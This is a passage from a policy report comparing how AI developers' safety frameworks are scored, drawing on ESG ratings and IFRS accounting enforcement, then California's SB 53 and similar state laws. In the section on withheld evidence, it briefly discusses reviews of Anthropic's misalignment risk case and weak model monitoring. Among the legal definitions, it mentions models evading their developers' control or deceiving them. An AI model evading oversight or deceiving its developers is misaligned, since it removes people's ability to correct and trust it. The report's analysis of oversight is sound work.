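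Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) has published no framework but received a D− in the safety frameworks domain, just below the D given to xAI, which has published one. According to Future of Life Institute, Z.ai's grade largely reflects Chinese regulation. This is defensible if the aim is to judge how well the company's risks are managed, whoever manages them, but it means the grade is not a score for a published document.

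### Scoring conduct against the White House pledges

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, on topics such as adversarial testing, security and watermarking. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on how far they had kept these commitments. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for an indicator if the company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had kept that part of the pledge.

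OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Apple scored 13 and the average was 52. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. The paper also lists Anthropic and Microsoft at 83 per cent, but at least one of the six members' listed scores is probably too high, because they average 77 per cent and the paper gives their average as 74. The mistake may be in Anthropic's or Microsoft's score, since the abstract names only OpenAI as the top scorer.

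This study comes closer than the others to measuring conduct, but it covers only what companies disclose. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero for protecting their models' files, though some may have good security and keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for watermarking and related ways of tracing content, partly because companies that make no audio or images got the points automatically. Meta earned its point for protecting children by partnering with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues themselves question whether commitments this vague are meaningful.

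Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6 per cent. They awarded about half of all the points, so two people marking at random at the same rate would have agreed about half the time. Their agreement was therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, even though the team had designed the questions to be easy to decide. The whole team settled the 117 disputed decisions by discussion. There were about seven disputed decisions per company, and each changes a company's score by 3.3 percentage points, which equals the gap between OpenAI and Google.

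### How the rankings compare

The table shows the results for companies that appear in at least two of the three scorings. A dash means the scorers did not cover the company.

| | METR's elements (of 9) | 65-criterion score | Index grade for frameworks | Index grade overall | White House pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | B− | C+ | 83% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C+ | C | 83% |
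| Meta | 9 | 21% | C− | D+ | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C | C | 80% (Google) |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | – | – | 83% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | – | – | 67% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | D | F | – |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | – | – | 50% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | – | – | 43% |

Anthropic and OpenAI rank at or near the top in all of these ratings, but the order below them depends on the method. Microsoft matches the leaders on the White House pledges, if its listed score is right, but its framework scores only at the median. Meta is a point ahead of Google DeepMind on the 65 criteria but behind it on both Index grades and on the White House pledges. AI Lab Watch, another set of ratings, gave Google DeepMind the same 20 per cent and Meta only 5. According to the study that used the 65 criteria, Meta's document describes its threat scenarios and monitoring more explicitly, while Google DeepMind's relies more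 on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other scorers also gave credit for safety research and model cards.

Part of any disagreement between the scorers may also reflect change over time, because they looked at different years. The White House scores stop at the end of 2024, and the 65-criterion study used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. By the time the Index panel graded Anthropic, version 3 had replaced it and loosened the company's commitment to pause.

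Across the eight companies with both a 65-criterion score and a White House score, the correlation is about 0.77, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. With only eight companies, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from roughly 0.1 to 0.96. All of these scorers also reward disclosure, and large companies with policy teams disclose more. Their scores could therefore agree because they reflect how much each company publishes, even if they are all wrong about which companies are safest.

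### Sustainability ratings

Investors have much more data on a similar problem. Rating agencies score thousands of companies on their environmental, social and governance records, and the agencies often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of the main agencies. The correlations between pairs of agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, so a company could easily get a high rating from one agency and a low rating from another.

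Sorting the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories showed three sources of disagreement. Differences in which topics agencies include accounted for 38 per cent of it, differences in how they assess the same topic for 56 per cent, and differences in the weight they give each topic for 6 per cent.

An invented example shows how each source works. One rater gives an AI company 40 for its thresholds and 80 for its security, and averages them to get 60. A second rater gives the same two marks but has a wider scope that includes whistleblowing, where the company gets 0, so the average is 40. A third rater covers only the original two topics but measures security by a stricter test, gives it 50, and gets an average of 45. A fourth rater accepts the original marks but uses different weights, counting thresholds three times as heavily as security, and gets 50.

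All three sources probably affect the scoring of AI companies. The Index and the 65-criterion study differ in scope, since only the Index includes military use. Weights can change the ranking when scores are close. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI on the 65 criteria comes from governance, where it scored 49 per cent against OpenAI's 35. If governance counted for 15 per cent of the total instead of 25, and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would lead 33 to 32.

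The reversal between Meta and Google DeepMind looks more like a result of how the frameworks were scored. The four indicators in the Index's frameworks domain have the same names as the study's four dimensions, so both sets of scorers had nearly the same list of topics. They still ranked the two companies in opposite order, though the newer documents and the panel's freedom to choose weights may have contributed.

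A common template could mainly reduce the disagreement over scope. If every framework has to cover the same topics, scorers have an obvious list to adopt, though they don't have to follow it. If AI scorers disagreed for the same reasons and in the same proportions as sustainability raters, eliminating the disagreement over scope would still leave more than half of the total. A template would reduce measurement differences only if it also specified the measure, for example by requiring every company to report a cyber test at a fixed token budget instead of just asking companies to describe their evaluations.

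Berg and his colleagues also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company seemed to influence its marks on individual topics. The Index could have this problem too, since reviewers who grade a company in several domains may carry an impression from one to the next. Outsiders cannot check this because the individual grades are confidential.

### Evidence that companies withhold

Scorers who rely on publications can't correct for what a company leaves out. METR had a chance to see how much this matters at Anthropic, which published a risk report in August 2026 and gave METR the internal version. The report argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low.

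Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

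The review was fairly light and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Still, it shows that a careful scorer with only the public report would have rated Anthropic's monitoring too highly and could not have detected the error from the public text.

METR found a similar gap in November, when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public report described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and an acknowledgement that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the July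 models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two well-informed readers could therefore have disagreed about the verdict itself because only one had seen the private evidence.

Companies can have good reasons for withholding evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and judged the redactions justified on balance. But readers of a redacted report have to trust someone else's judgment about the missing parts.

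Comparisons between companies are especially unreliable because the gap between public and private evidence probably varies from one company to the next. Suppose two developers publish equally reassuring accounts of their monitoring and have the same unpublished failures. If only one invites a reviewer, who reports that the monitoring is weaker than it looked, that developer will look worse on the public record. A scorer who marks it down would be penalising it for being open.

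Sending the same reviewer to several companies would reduce this problem, and METR has tried it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. Using a single reviewer with one method avoids much of the measurement disagreement found among sustainability raters, if the companies grant similar access. The companies took part voluntarily, so one with more to hide could have declined.

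Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that readers don't have to accept the investigators' judgment either. Competitors would also benefit, because legal and social obstacles make it hard for them to exchange detailed information in private. Researchers at AI companies already read one another's system cards and risk reports for practical ideas, but they often find too little detail to copy a method and test whether it works on their own models.

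## International accounting standards and the effect of enforcement

AI companies have never all had to follow the same standard, so nobody knows how much more comparable their frameworks would become if they did. Most listed companies in the European Union made such a change in 2005, when they moved from national accounting rules to International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which the IASB writes. Researchers can compare thousands of companies' accounts from before and after the change. They broadly agree that something improved, but disagree about how much of the improvement came from the standards rather than from inspections that some governments began at the same time.

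### Reputable standards in four Asian countries

Some evidence from before the switch suggested that good standards might not be enough. Ball, Robin and Wu (2003), in *Incentives versus standards*, studied Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which had all taken their standards from British, American or international sources. Accountants widely regarded these standards as better than the rules of code-law countries such as France and Germany, where the state traditionally wrote accounting into law. But managers and auditors in the four countries had weak incentives to report well.

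Nobes (2011), in *International Variations in IFRS Adoption and Practice*, gives a general reason why such incentives vary. Families, banks and governments that finance a company often appoint board members or see its figures privately, so they have little need for published accounts. Small shareholders lack this access and depend on what the company publishes.

Ball and his colleagues measured the quality of accounts by how promptly companies recognised changes in their value, particularly losses. Suppose a factory loses its main customer and its value falls from $10 million to $6 million. Investors hear about it and the share price falls at once. A prompt company takes the $4 million off this year's profit, while a slow one keeps the factory at its old value and lets the loss reduce its profits gradually over several years. Managers rarely want to report bad news quickly, so prompt reporting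 of losses is a reasonable sign that something is making them do it.

Researchers usually estimate this by relating profit to the stock return, much as De Franco and his colleagues did for comparability, but with an extra slope for bad years:

Earnings = a₀ + a₁ × D + b₀ × Return + b₁ × D × Return + error

D is 1 if the return was negative and 0 otherwise, so b₁ measures how much more strongly profit responds to bad news than to good. If b₀ is 0.05 and b₁ is 0.25 (invented figures), a 20 per cent fall in the share price reduces the same year's profit by 0.30 × 20, or 6 per cent of market value, ignoring the intercepts. If b₁ is only 0.05, the reduction is 2 per cent of market value, and the rest of the loss has to be recognised in later years.

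The four countries did no better on timeliness than code-law countries. Ball and his colleagues concluded that it is misleading to classify countries by their standards while ignoring incentives, as textbooks and advocates of international standards often did.

Holthausen (2003), in *Testing the Relative Power of Accounting Standards Versus Incentives*, accepted that the evidence was consistent with a large role for incentives, enforcement and ownership, but objected to the study's inferences about the quality of the accounts and the standards. Part of the problem, according to Isidro and Raonic (2012) in *Firm incentives, institutional complexity and the quality of “harmonized” accounting numbers*, is that the study assumes the four countries' standards were good. Those standards differed from one another, shared only a common origin, and were of uncertain quality. If they were mediocre,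 poor accounts would not be evidence that good standards fail. Prompt loss recognition is also only one measure of quality. A company that wrote down its assets at every bad rumour would score well on it and still have misleading accounts.

Isidro and Raonic therefore examined 7,854 annual reports from 26 countries in 2006 and 2007, when IFRS was mandatory for every company in the sample. The quality of the reports still varied a great deal. It was higher where analysts followed a company closely, where audit fees were higher and where the company needed outside finance. These features of individual companies explained more of the variation than features of their countries did. The study's design avoids Holthausen's objection about unequal standards, but it can't show whether IFRS had improved quality because the sample contains no accounts from before the switch.

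### What changed in 2005

The EU's 2002 regulation required most listed companies to use IFRS in their consolidated accounts, which cover a parent company and its subsidiaries together, for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2005. The change was fairly small for British companies but large for those in Luxembourg. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013) reports that, on a scale counting differences from IFRS in 21 areas of accounting, the UK's national rules scored 1 and Luxembourg's scored 18.

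The switch to IFRS is useful to researchers because it did not affect every company in the same way. Some, especially in Germany, had already adopted IFRS voluntarily. Others were exempt or could wait two more years. Companies also close their books in different months, so some first reported under IFRS for the year ending December 2005 and others for the year ending June 2006. Comparing these groups within the same country and quarter removes much of the effect of other economic changes.

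The regulation also required governments to take appropriate measures to make companies comply, but did not specify which ones. Some governments created new inspectors or gave existing ones more power, and others carried on much as before. This created an unplanned experiment, because companies had the same rules in countries where the likelihood of an inspection was very different.

### Market liquidity and the five countries

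An early study, *Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2008), covered 26 countries and found that market liquidity rose on average when International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) became mandatory. Liquidity is the ease of trading a share at low cost. A dealer who buys a share at $99.50 and sells it at $100.50 charges a spread of 1 per cent. Dealers widen the spread when they suspect that the other trader knows more than they do, so better public accounts should narrow it. But the researchers cautioned against attributing the whole improvement to IFRS, since many countries had also improved enforcement.

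Christensen, Hail and Leuz tested that suspicion with 613,752 quarterly observations of companies in 56 countries, from 2001 to 2009. They asked national regulators and technical partners at the accounting firm PwC whether and when enforcement had changed substantially, and checked the answers against public records. Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK had all made such a change around the time of the switch. (Norway is not an EU member but follows the EU's market rules.)

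The changes to enforcement were practical. Britain's review panel had mostly waited for complaints, but by April 2005 it was choosing companies by risk and at random. It went on to review 200 to 300 reports a year. Germany created a panel that checked about 130 companies, or 15 per cent of those listed, in each of its first two years. It found errors in roughly a third of them and published the errors. Before the changes, Finland had not enforced accounting rules at all.

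The main estimate compares three groups of companies that had to adopt IFRS:

Illiquidity = a + b₁ × (IFRS with new enforcement) + b₂ × (IFRS in other EU countries) + b₃ × (IFRS outside the EU) + controls + error

Illiquidity here is the logarithm of an index that combines the spread with three other trading measures, so a negative b means easier trading. The controls include company size, share turnover, volatility, country, industry and events common to each group in a given quarter. The estimates of b₁ run from −0.195 to −0.259. Since e^−0.195 is about 0.82 and e^−0.259 about 0.77, illiquidity fell by 18 to 23 per cent in the five countries. The estimates for the other two groups were not statistically significant. Further tests covered countries that changed enforcement at some other time:

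| Countries | What changed | Improvement in liquidity |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, Germany, Netherlands, Norway, UK | IFRS and enforcement together | 18–23% |
| Other EU countries | IFRS | Not significant |
| Countries outside the EU that adopted IFRS | IFRS | Not significant |
| IFRS countries that changed enforcement at another time, such as Sweden and Hong Kong | Enforcement | 16% |
| Japan | Enforcement, without IFRS | 15% |

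Good institutions and proper application of IFRS do not seem enough to explain the liquidity gains in the five countries. Australia had a tradition of enforcement similar to Britain's and adopted IFRS without changing its enforcement, and liquidity there did not improve significantly. Companies that had already adopted IFRS voluntarily provide stronger evidence. Their standards barely changed in 2005, yet their shares became easier to trade in the five countries, by about as much as those of first-time adopters, with no significant gain in the other EU countries.

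Christensen and colleagues conclude that the new standards were probably not an important cause of the rise in liquidity. They are more cautious about attributing the rise to enforcement, because governments that tightened inspections may have made other reforms too. Germany, for example, tightened its audit rules in the same year. The researchers also had to judge which enforcement changes were substantial. They put Denmark, which strengthened its enforcement more gradually, in the "no change" group. This may be why one version of the analysis did find a gain in well-governed EU countries without new enforcement.

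The standards may also have helped. In a simplified version of the study's analysis, spreads narrowed by significantly more in countries that had both IFRS and new enforcement than the two separate effects combined, although the broader liquidity index showed no significant extra gain. An inspector may well find it easier to enforce a clear international rulebook than a vague national one. The results from Japan show only that enforcement can have an effect without IFRS.

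### Serious adopters and label adopters

National averages also hide differences between companies in the same country. *Adopting a Label* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2013) divides companies that adopted IFRS or its predecessor into "serious" adopters, which switched as part of a wider effort to be more open, and "label" adopters, which changed little except the name of their standards. It sorts them by how a company's incentives to report well, its actual reporting and its outside reporting environment changed around the time of the switch.

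Among companies that voluntarily adopted international accounting standards, liquidity and the cost of capital often did not change on average. But liquidity rose and the cost of capital fell for companies that adopted the standards seriously, while those that adopted them in name only had neither benefit. The results were similar when the standards became mandatory.

An average can therefore be close to zero even though some companies have changed a good deal. Gains among companies that take IFRS seriously may not come from IFRS itself. A company that hires better auditors, publishes more and adopts IFRS in the same year might have gained as much without IFRS. Daske and his colleagues caution that such effects reflect companies' broader reporting strategies as well as the standards.

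### National habits within IFRS

Even a company that complies fully with IFRS can choose between methods for some items. For example, it can list its expenses by purpose, such as the cost of goods sold, or by type, such as total wages. Erlend Kvaal and Christopher Nobes showed in 2010 that large companies' choices under IFRS followed national patterns. Nobes extended this work in a 2011 report, in which he predicted how companies in Australia, France, Germany, Spain and the UK would make 13 such choices if they kept to their old national practice, then compared the predictions with what the largest listed companies did in 2005.

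Companies had largely kept their old accounting habits, and the statistical evidence for this was strong. By 2008 they had changed few of their choices. The main exception was pensions, where companies in continental Europe adopted the British practice of keeping certain losses out of the main profit figure. Nobes found no economic reason for the remaining national differences. Smaller listed German companies kept to tradition even more than the largest ones.

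A French report and a British one can both be "prepared under IFRS" and sometimes still use different methods, because the standards offer options. Some of these choices affect only the layout of the accounts, and an analyst who knows about them can allow for them, which is why Nobes provides a chart of typical practice by country. Nobes recommends that the IASB remove most of the options.

### Evidence that comparability improved

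Unlike these studies, others directly measured whether the accounts of companies in different countries had become more alike, and their results are more favourable to common standards.

Barth, Landsman and colleagues (2010), in *Are International Accounting Standards-Based and US GAAP-Based Accounting Amounts Comparable?*, asked whether non-US companies using IFRS reported figures comparable with those of American companies using the American standards, US GAAP. They looked at how similarly the two groups' accounting reflected economic outcomes and how closely each group's figures related to share prices. In the version published in 2012, the foreign companies were more comparable with American ones under IFRS than they had been under their own national standards. The improvement was greater for companies required to adopt IFRS than for those that chose to, and greater in countries with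 strong enforcement.

Significant differences remained between IFRS and US GAAP. Nobes gives an extreme example in the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, which had to report its net assets under both in 2006. They came to £9.6 billion under IFRS and £34.7 billion under US GAAP. Any ratio based on net assets, such as the return on shareholders' money, would differ more than threefold between the two.

Yip and Young (2012), in *Does Mandatory IFRS Adoption Improve Information Comparability?*, compared companies in 17 European countries before and after they had to adopt IFRS. Using the approach of De Franco and his colleagues, they measured, among other things, how similarly companies' accounts reflected economic events. To check whether accounts had just become more uniform, they also compared companies in the same industry with companies in different ones. After the switch, similar companies in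 different countries looked more alike, but dissimilar companies did not. This matters because a standard that made every company's accounts look alike would have made dissimilar companies look more alike too. Yip and Young also found some evidence that the improvement depended on the institutions around each company.

Wang (2014), in *Accounting Standards Harmonization and Financial Statement Comparability*, tested comparability by studying how investors react to foreign companies' earnings. When a German carmaker announces its profit, for example, investors may learn something about a French carmaker that has not yet reported, and the French company's share price moves. Investors should learn more if both companies measure profit in the same way. In a global sample, a company's share price reacted more strongly to a foreign company's earnings when both used the same standards.

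That could simply be because countries with the same standards also have similar economies. Wang therefore looked at how share prices reacted to announcements by companies that had adopted IFRS voluntarily, before and after other companies had to adopt it. The announcing companies used IFRS throughout, but many of the companies whose share prices might react had only just switched. The share prices of those that switched reacted significantly more to the announcements than before, while those of companies that never adopted IFRS did not.

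This comparison partly answers the argument about enforcement. If stricter inspection had made the voluntary adopters' announcements more reliable, companies outside IFRS should also have reacted more strongly to them. Enforcement might still have made the link easier to see by improving the newly switched companies' own accounts. Even so, Wang's result is probably the best evidence that shared standards themselves helped investors compare companies across borders.

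### Why the results can both hold

The favourable and sceptical studies mostly measured different things. Liquidity depends on how much traders fear that somebody else knows more about a company, and an inspector who catches false figures reduces that fear whichever standards the company uses. Comparability depends on whether one company's profit helps investors interpret another's, and a common accounting method can improve comparability even if the accounts are no more honest.

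Old national habits can also survive while comparability improves. Suppose that two countries' rules differ on 17 points, and that after both adopt IFRS their companies still choose differently on 5. Nobes would correctly find a clear national pattern in the 5, and Yip and Young would correctly find that the accounts had become much more alike. Wang likewise tests how far shared standards narrow the range of companies' choices, without assuming that those choices become identical in practice.

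Some disagreement remains. If IFRS had made companies much more comparable everywhere, companies that already used it should have gained from having more companies to be compared with. Christensen and his colleagues looked for this gain in liquidity and found it only where enforcement had also changed. The gain in comparability may have been too small to affect the bid-ask spread, or it may have been largest in the countries where enforcement changed, as Barth and her colleagues' results on enforcement suggest. Later research is consistent with this, finding large gains in comparability only among companies that had strong reasons to comply.

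The most likely explanation is that common standards made honest companies' figures easier to compare, while enforcement and incentives determined how many companies applied the standards seriously. Shared standards and enforcement are poor substitutes for each other. Strict inspection can't make a French and a British company's figures comparable if each company is correctly following a different rule, and a shared rule doesn't help if one company ignores it.

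### What carries over to safety frameworks

The distinction between serious and label adoption carries over most easily. The thresholds that xAI only "may utilize" look like a case of adopting the label. Daske and his colleagues identified serious adopters by what else changed around the switch, and one could do the same for AI. If a developer signs up to a new template and its testing budgets, safeguards and release decisions stay exactly as they were, it has probably taken only the label. (It might already have been doing everything the template asks, so one would need to know where it started.)

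Nobes's findings suggest that if a standard for AI evaluations let developers choose among several methods, each developer would probably keep testing as it does now while truthfully claiming to follow the standard.

The new enforcement regimes also offer a model for outside review. Germany's panel was a private organisation with no official powers, and companies could refuse to cooperate, but it could refer cases to the national financial regulator, which did have powers. METR's reviews of Anthropic are also private and voluntary, but METR has no such regulator to refer cases to. Regulators who choose what to inspect also learn things they would miss if they waited for complaints. With only a dozen or two developers, a reviewer could examine all of them rather than a random sample.

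*Incentives and institutions in accounting* (2016), from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants in England and Wales, observes that vigorous enforcement creates a demand for more detailed requirements, because companies want to be sure that they have complied. Stronger enforcement of AI safety commitments would have the same effect. A developer facing fines for misjudging "meaningful uplift" would soon ask for a numerical threshold, and developers would then aim to stay just below it, as companies did when they structured leases at 89 per cent to avoid a 90 per cent threshold.

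The finding that standards mattered less than enforcement applies less well to AI developers. Every country in these studies already had accounting standards, and some of the national rules were close to IFRS. Companies had auditors, shareholders who could sue or sell, and a share price that reacted to bad news. The regulators who became stricter already had rules to enforce, which in Japan were the national standards. So the research estimates the effect of replacing one developed set of standards with another, which may well be very small, whereas AI developers would be adopting their first set. An inspector checking their biological thresholds today could establish whether each company had followed its own document, but not whether two companies had treated the same danger alike, because they have no common rule.

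Accounting errors also tend to be discovered. A company that overstates its profit will eventually run short of cash, and investors and regulators can then see which figures were wrong. A developer that sets its threshold too high, however, may release several models without any disaster, either because the models were safe or because nobody had yet tried to misuse them. An outsider could not tell which from the developer's later results, so reviewers would have to judge the tests themselves and could not rely on later events to show which of their verdicts were wrong.

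## Disclosure laws in California and the European Union

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, 2025). The European Union's AI Act contains similar duties, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching them since August 2026. Both laws turn many of the headings in the Seoul pledge into legal requirements, so they are a good test of how much a compulsory template makes frameworks comparable.

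The California Legislature wanted developers' reports to be comparable. In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it states that not all developers report consistently and sufficiently, and it calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The rest of the act makes reporting mandatory but standardises little of it.

### What a Californian framework must contain

The act's main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In its framework, the company must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects.

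| | Subject | What the act fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use of national and international standards and industry best practice | Nothing (it names no standard) |
| 2 | Defining and assessing danger thresholds | The kind of harm, but no level of capability and no test |
| 3 | Applying safeguards in response to those assessments | Nothing |
| 4 | Reviewing the assessments and safeguards | The occasion: a decision to release a model or use it extensively in-house |
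| 5 | Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Nothing |
| 6 | Updating the framework | A review at least once a year, and publication of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| 7 | Protecting unreleased model files | Nothing |
| 8 | Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | A definition, and a deadline of 15 days for telling the state |
| 9 | Internal governance | Nothing |
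| 10 | Risks from the company's own use of its models | The framework must cover models that get around oversight, and the state must receive regular summaries |

Items 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 only name a subject to address. A developer could satisfy item 5 by explaining that it rarely uses third parties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also reads the act as making outside assessment optional. Legislators added a requirement for it in July 2025 but removed it from the final text. The other five items specify some content, mostly definitions, dates and occasions. None of the ten sets a capability level, a test or a minimum safeguard.

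The act is more specific about routine product details than about risk assessments. For each new frontier model, the developer must publish a report giving its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. These items are easy to compare across developers. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but it decides what form those summaries take. It may redact its documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

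### The definition of catastrophic risk

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

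The act therefore gives every developer the same harm to look for, which the Seoul pledge did not do. But it sets no probability threshold for a "foreseeable and material" risk, so one company might count a one-in-a-thousand chance and another might not.

The cyber part is narrower than it appears. If a criminal directs a model step by step, a human is arguably overseeing the attack, so the attack may fall outside the definition however much the model helped. The damage must also come from a single incident. A model that lets criminals break into 30,000 small firms a year, at a cost of $100,000 each, does $3 billion of damage, but a court might well count that as 30,000 incidents. OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns scaling cyber operations, would be more likely to cover that model.

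The definition also excludes information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's chatbot that gives the same answer. This removes one version of the moving baseline, and is one of the few places where the act makes the substance of frameworks more comparable, although a company can still choose another baseline for its own thresholds.

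### Penalties for breaking one's own framework

The act bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

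A large developer that makes such a statement, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The act doesn't set a shared level of danger, so it has no penalty for exceeding one.

This design seems to reward vague promises. Suppose one company promises in its framework to make at least 50 attempts at each dangerous task before a release, and another promises "appropriate testing". Both release a model after ten attempts. The first company has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although both gave the public the same protection. A competent lawyer would therefore advise the first company to delete the number. A commitment like xAI's, which describes thresholds it "may utilize", would be almost impossible to break.

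The act does, however, require the framework to describe all ten subjects, so a company can't simply leave out the hard ones. The ban on misleading statements applies to companies whether their frameworks are vague or precise. A developer that loosens its framework must publish the new text and a justification, which critics can then examine. On a literal reading, though, the developer has 30 days to publish them, so it could change the framework and release a model before disclosing the change.

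The maximum penalty for one violation is also small, equal to 2.4 hours of revenue for a company that takes in $10 million a day. It gives such a company little reason to keep its promises or to avoid making them. An official finding that the company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Separating the documents lets a company make ambitious or experimental promises in one of them without risking a penalty for breaking those promises, though the ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk would still apply to both.

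### The argument for flexible disclosure

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. There is also a serious argument for leaving so much open. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report published by the Carnegie Endowment in November, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments write detailed rules now, they may entrench bad ones, but if they wait, society stays exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose what they do and why, so that later rules can be based on better evidence. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

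This argument is persuasive for 2025, when a compulsory test would probably have been a poor one. A law built around a score on the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, would already be out of date. Even loose disclosure rules produce some useful evidence, because a legislator who reads ten frameworks can see which safeguards every company already uses and could make those compulsory with little added burden.

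Learning which approach works best from such documents is harder. That would require knowing how the approaches turned out, and catastrophes are too rare to provide the data. Incident reports could help, because all developers report under the same definition of a critical safety incident. But that definition covers only incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The state will also anonymise its annual summaries of these incidents, which begin in January 2027, so the public won't be able to use them to compare companies.

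Singer and colleagues don't treat the law as finished. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models and verify what companies tell it, and they list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state still has to make. The act gives no agency an explicit power to prescribe that detail, so a demand for more would have to come from the attorney general's reading of the statute or from new legislation. (Several people who worked on the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports.)

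### How three companies set their thresholds

Developers answer item 2, on thresholds, in different ways. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or irreversible. It then defines High and Critical levels for that risk. Google DeepMind's researchers ask how a model could contribute to severe harm in a given field, then look for the lowest level of ability at which it could do so. Anthropic uses tiers of cyber risk in its compliance framework and an overall argument in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

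Each approach describes how a company defines and assesses thresholds, so each seems to satisfy item 2. But the companies don't define severe harm on the same scale. OpenAI's 2025 text defines it as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, while Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe". A model that might help someone kill 200 people falls within California's definition of catastrophic risk but well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's High level might still cover such a model, because it describes an ability and not a death toll.

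The attorney general could perhaps argue that a threshold set at thousands of deaths is too high to identify the risks that the act defines. That would come closest to enforcing a shared level under SB 53. The case would be hard to win, because item 2 requires a description and the company would have supplied one.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since adopted "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has the same computing and revenue cut-offs as SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office, as Dunne (2026) notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

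Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law and explains each deviation, and the company publishes a redacted copy of the report. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each.

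An annual audit should make it harder for developers to adopt a framework in name only, much as stricter inspection seems to have done in accounting. But the Illinois auditor checks whether each developer complies with the act and its own framework, and does not compare developers with one another.

### The European code of practice

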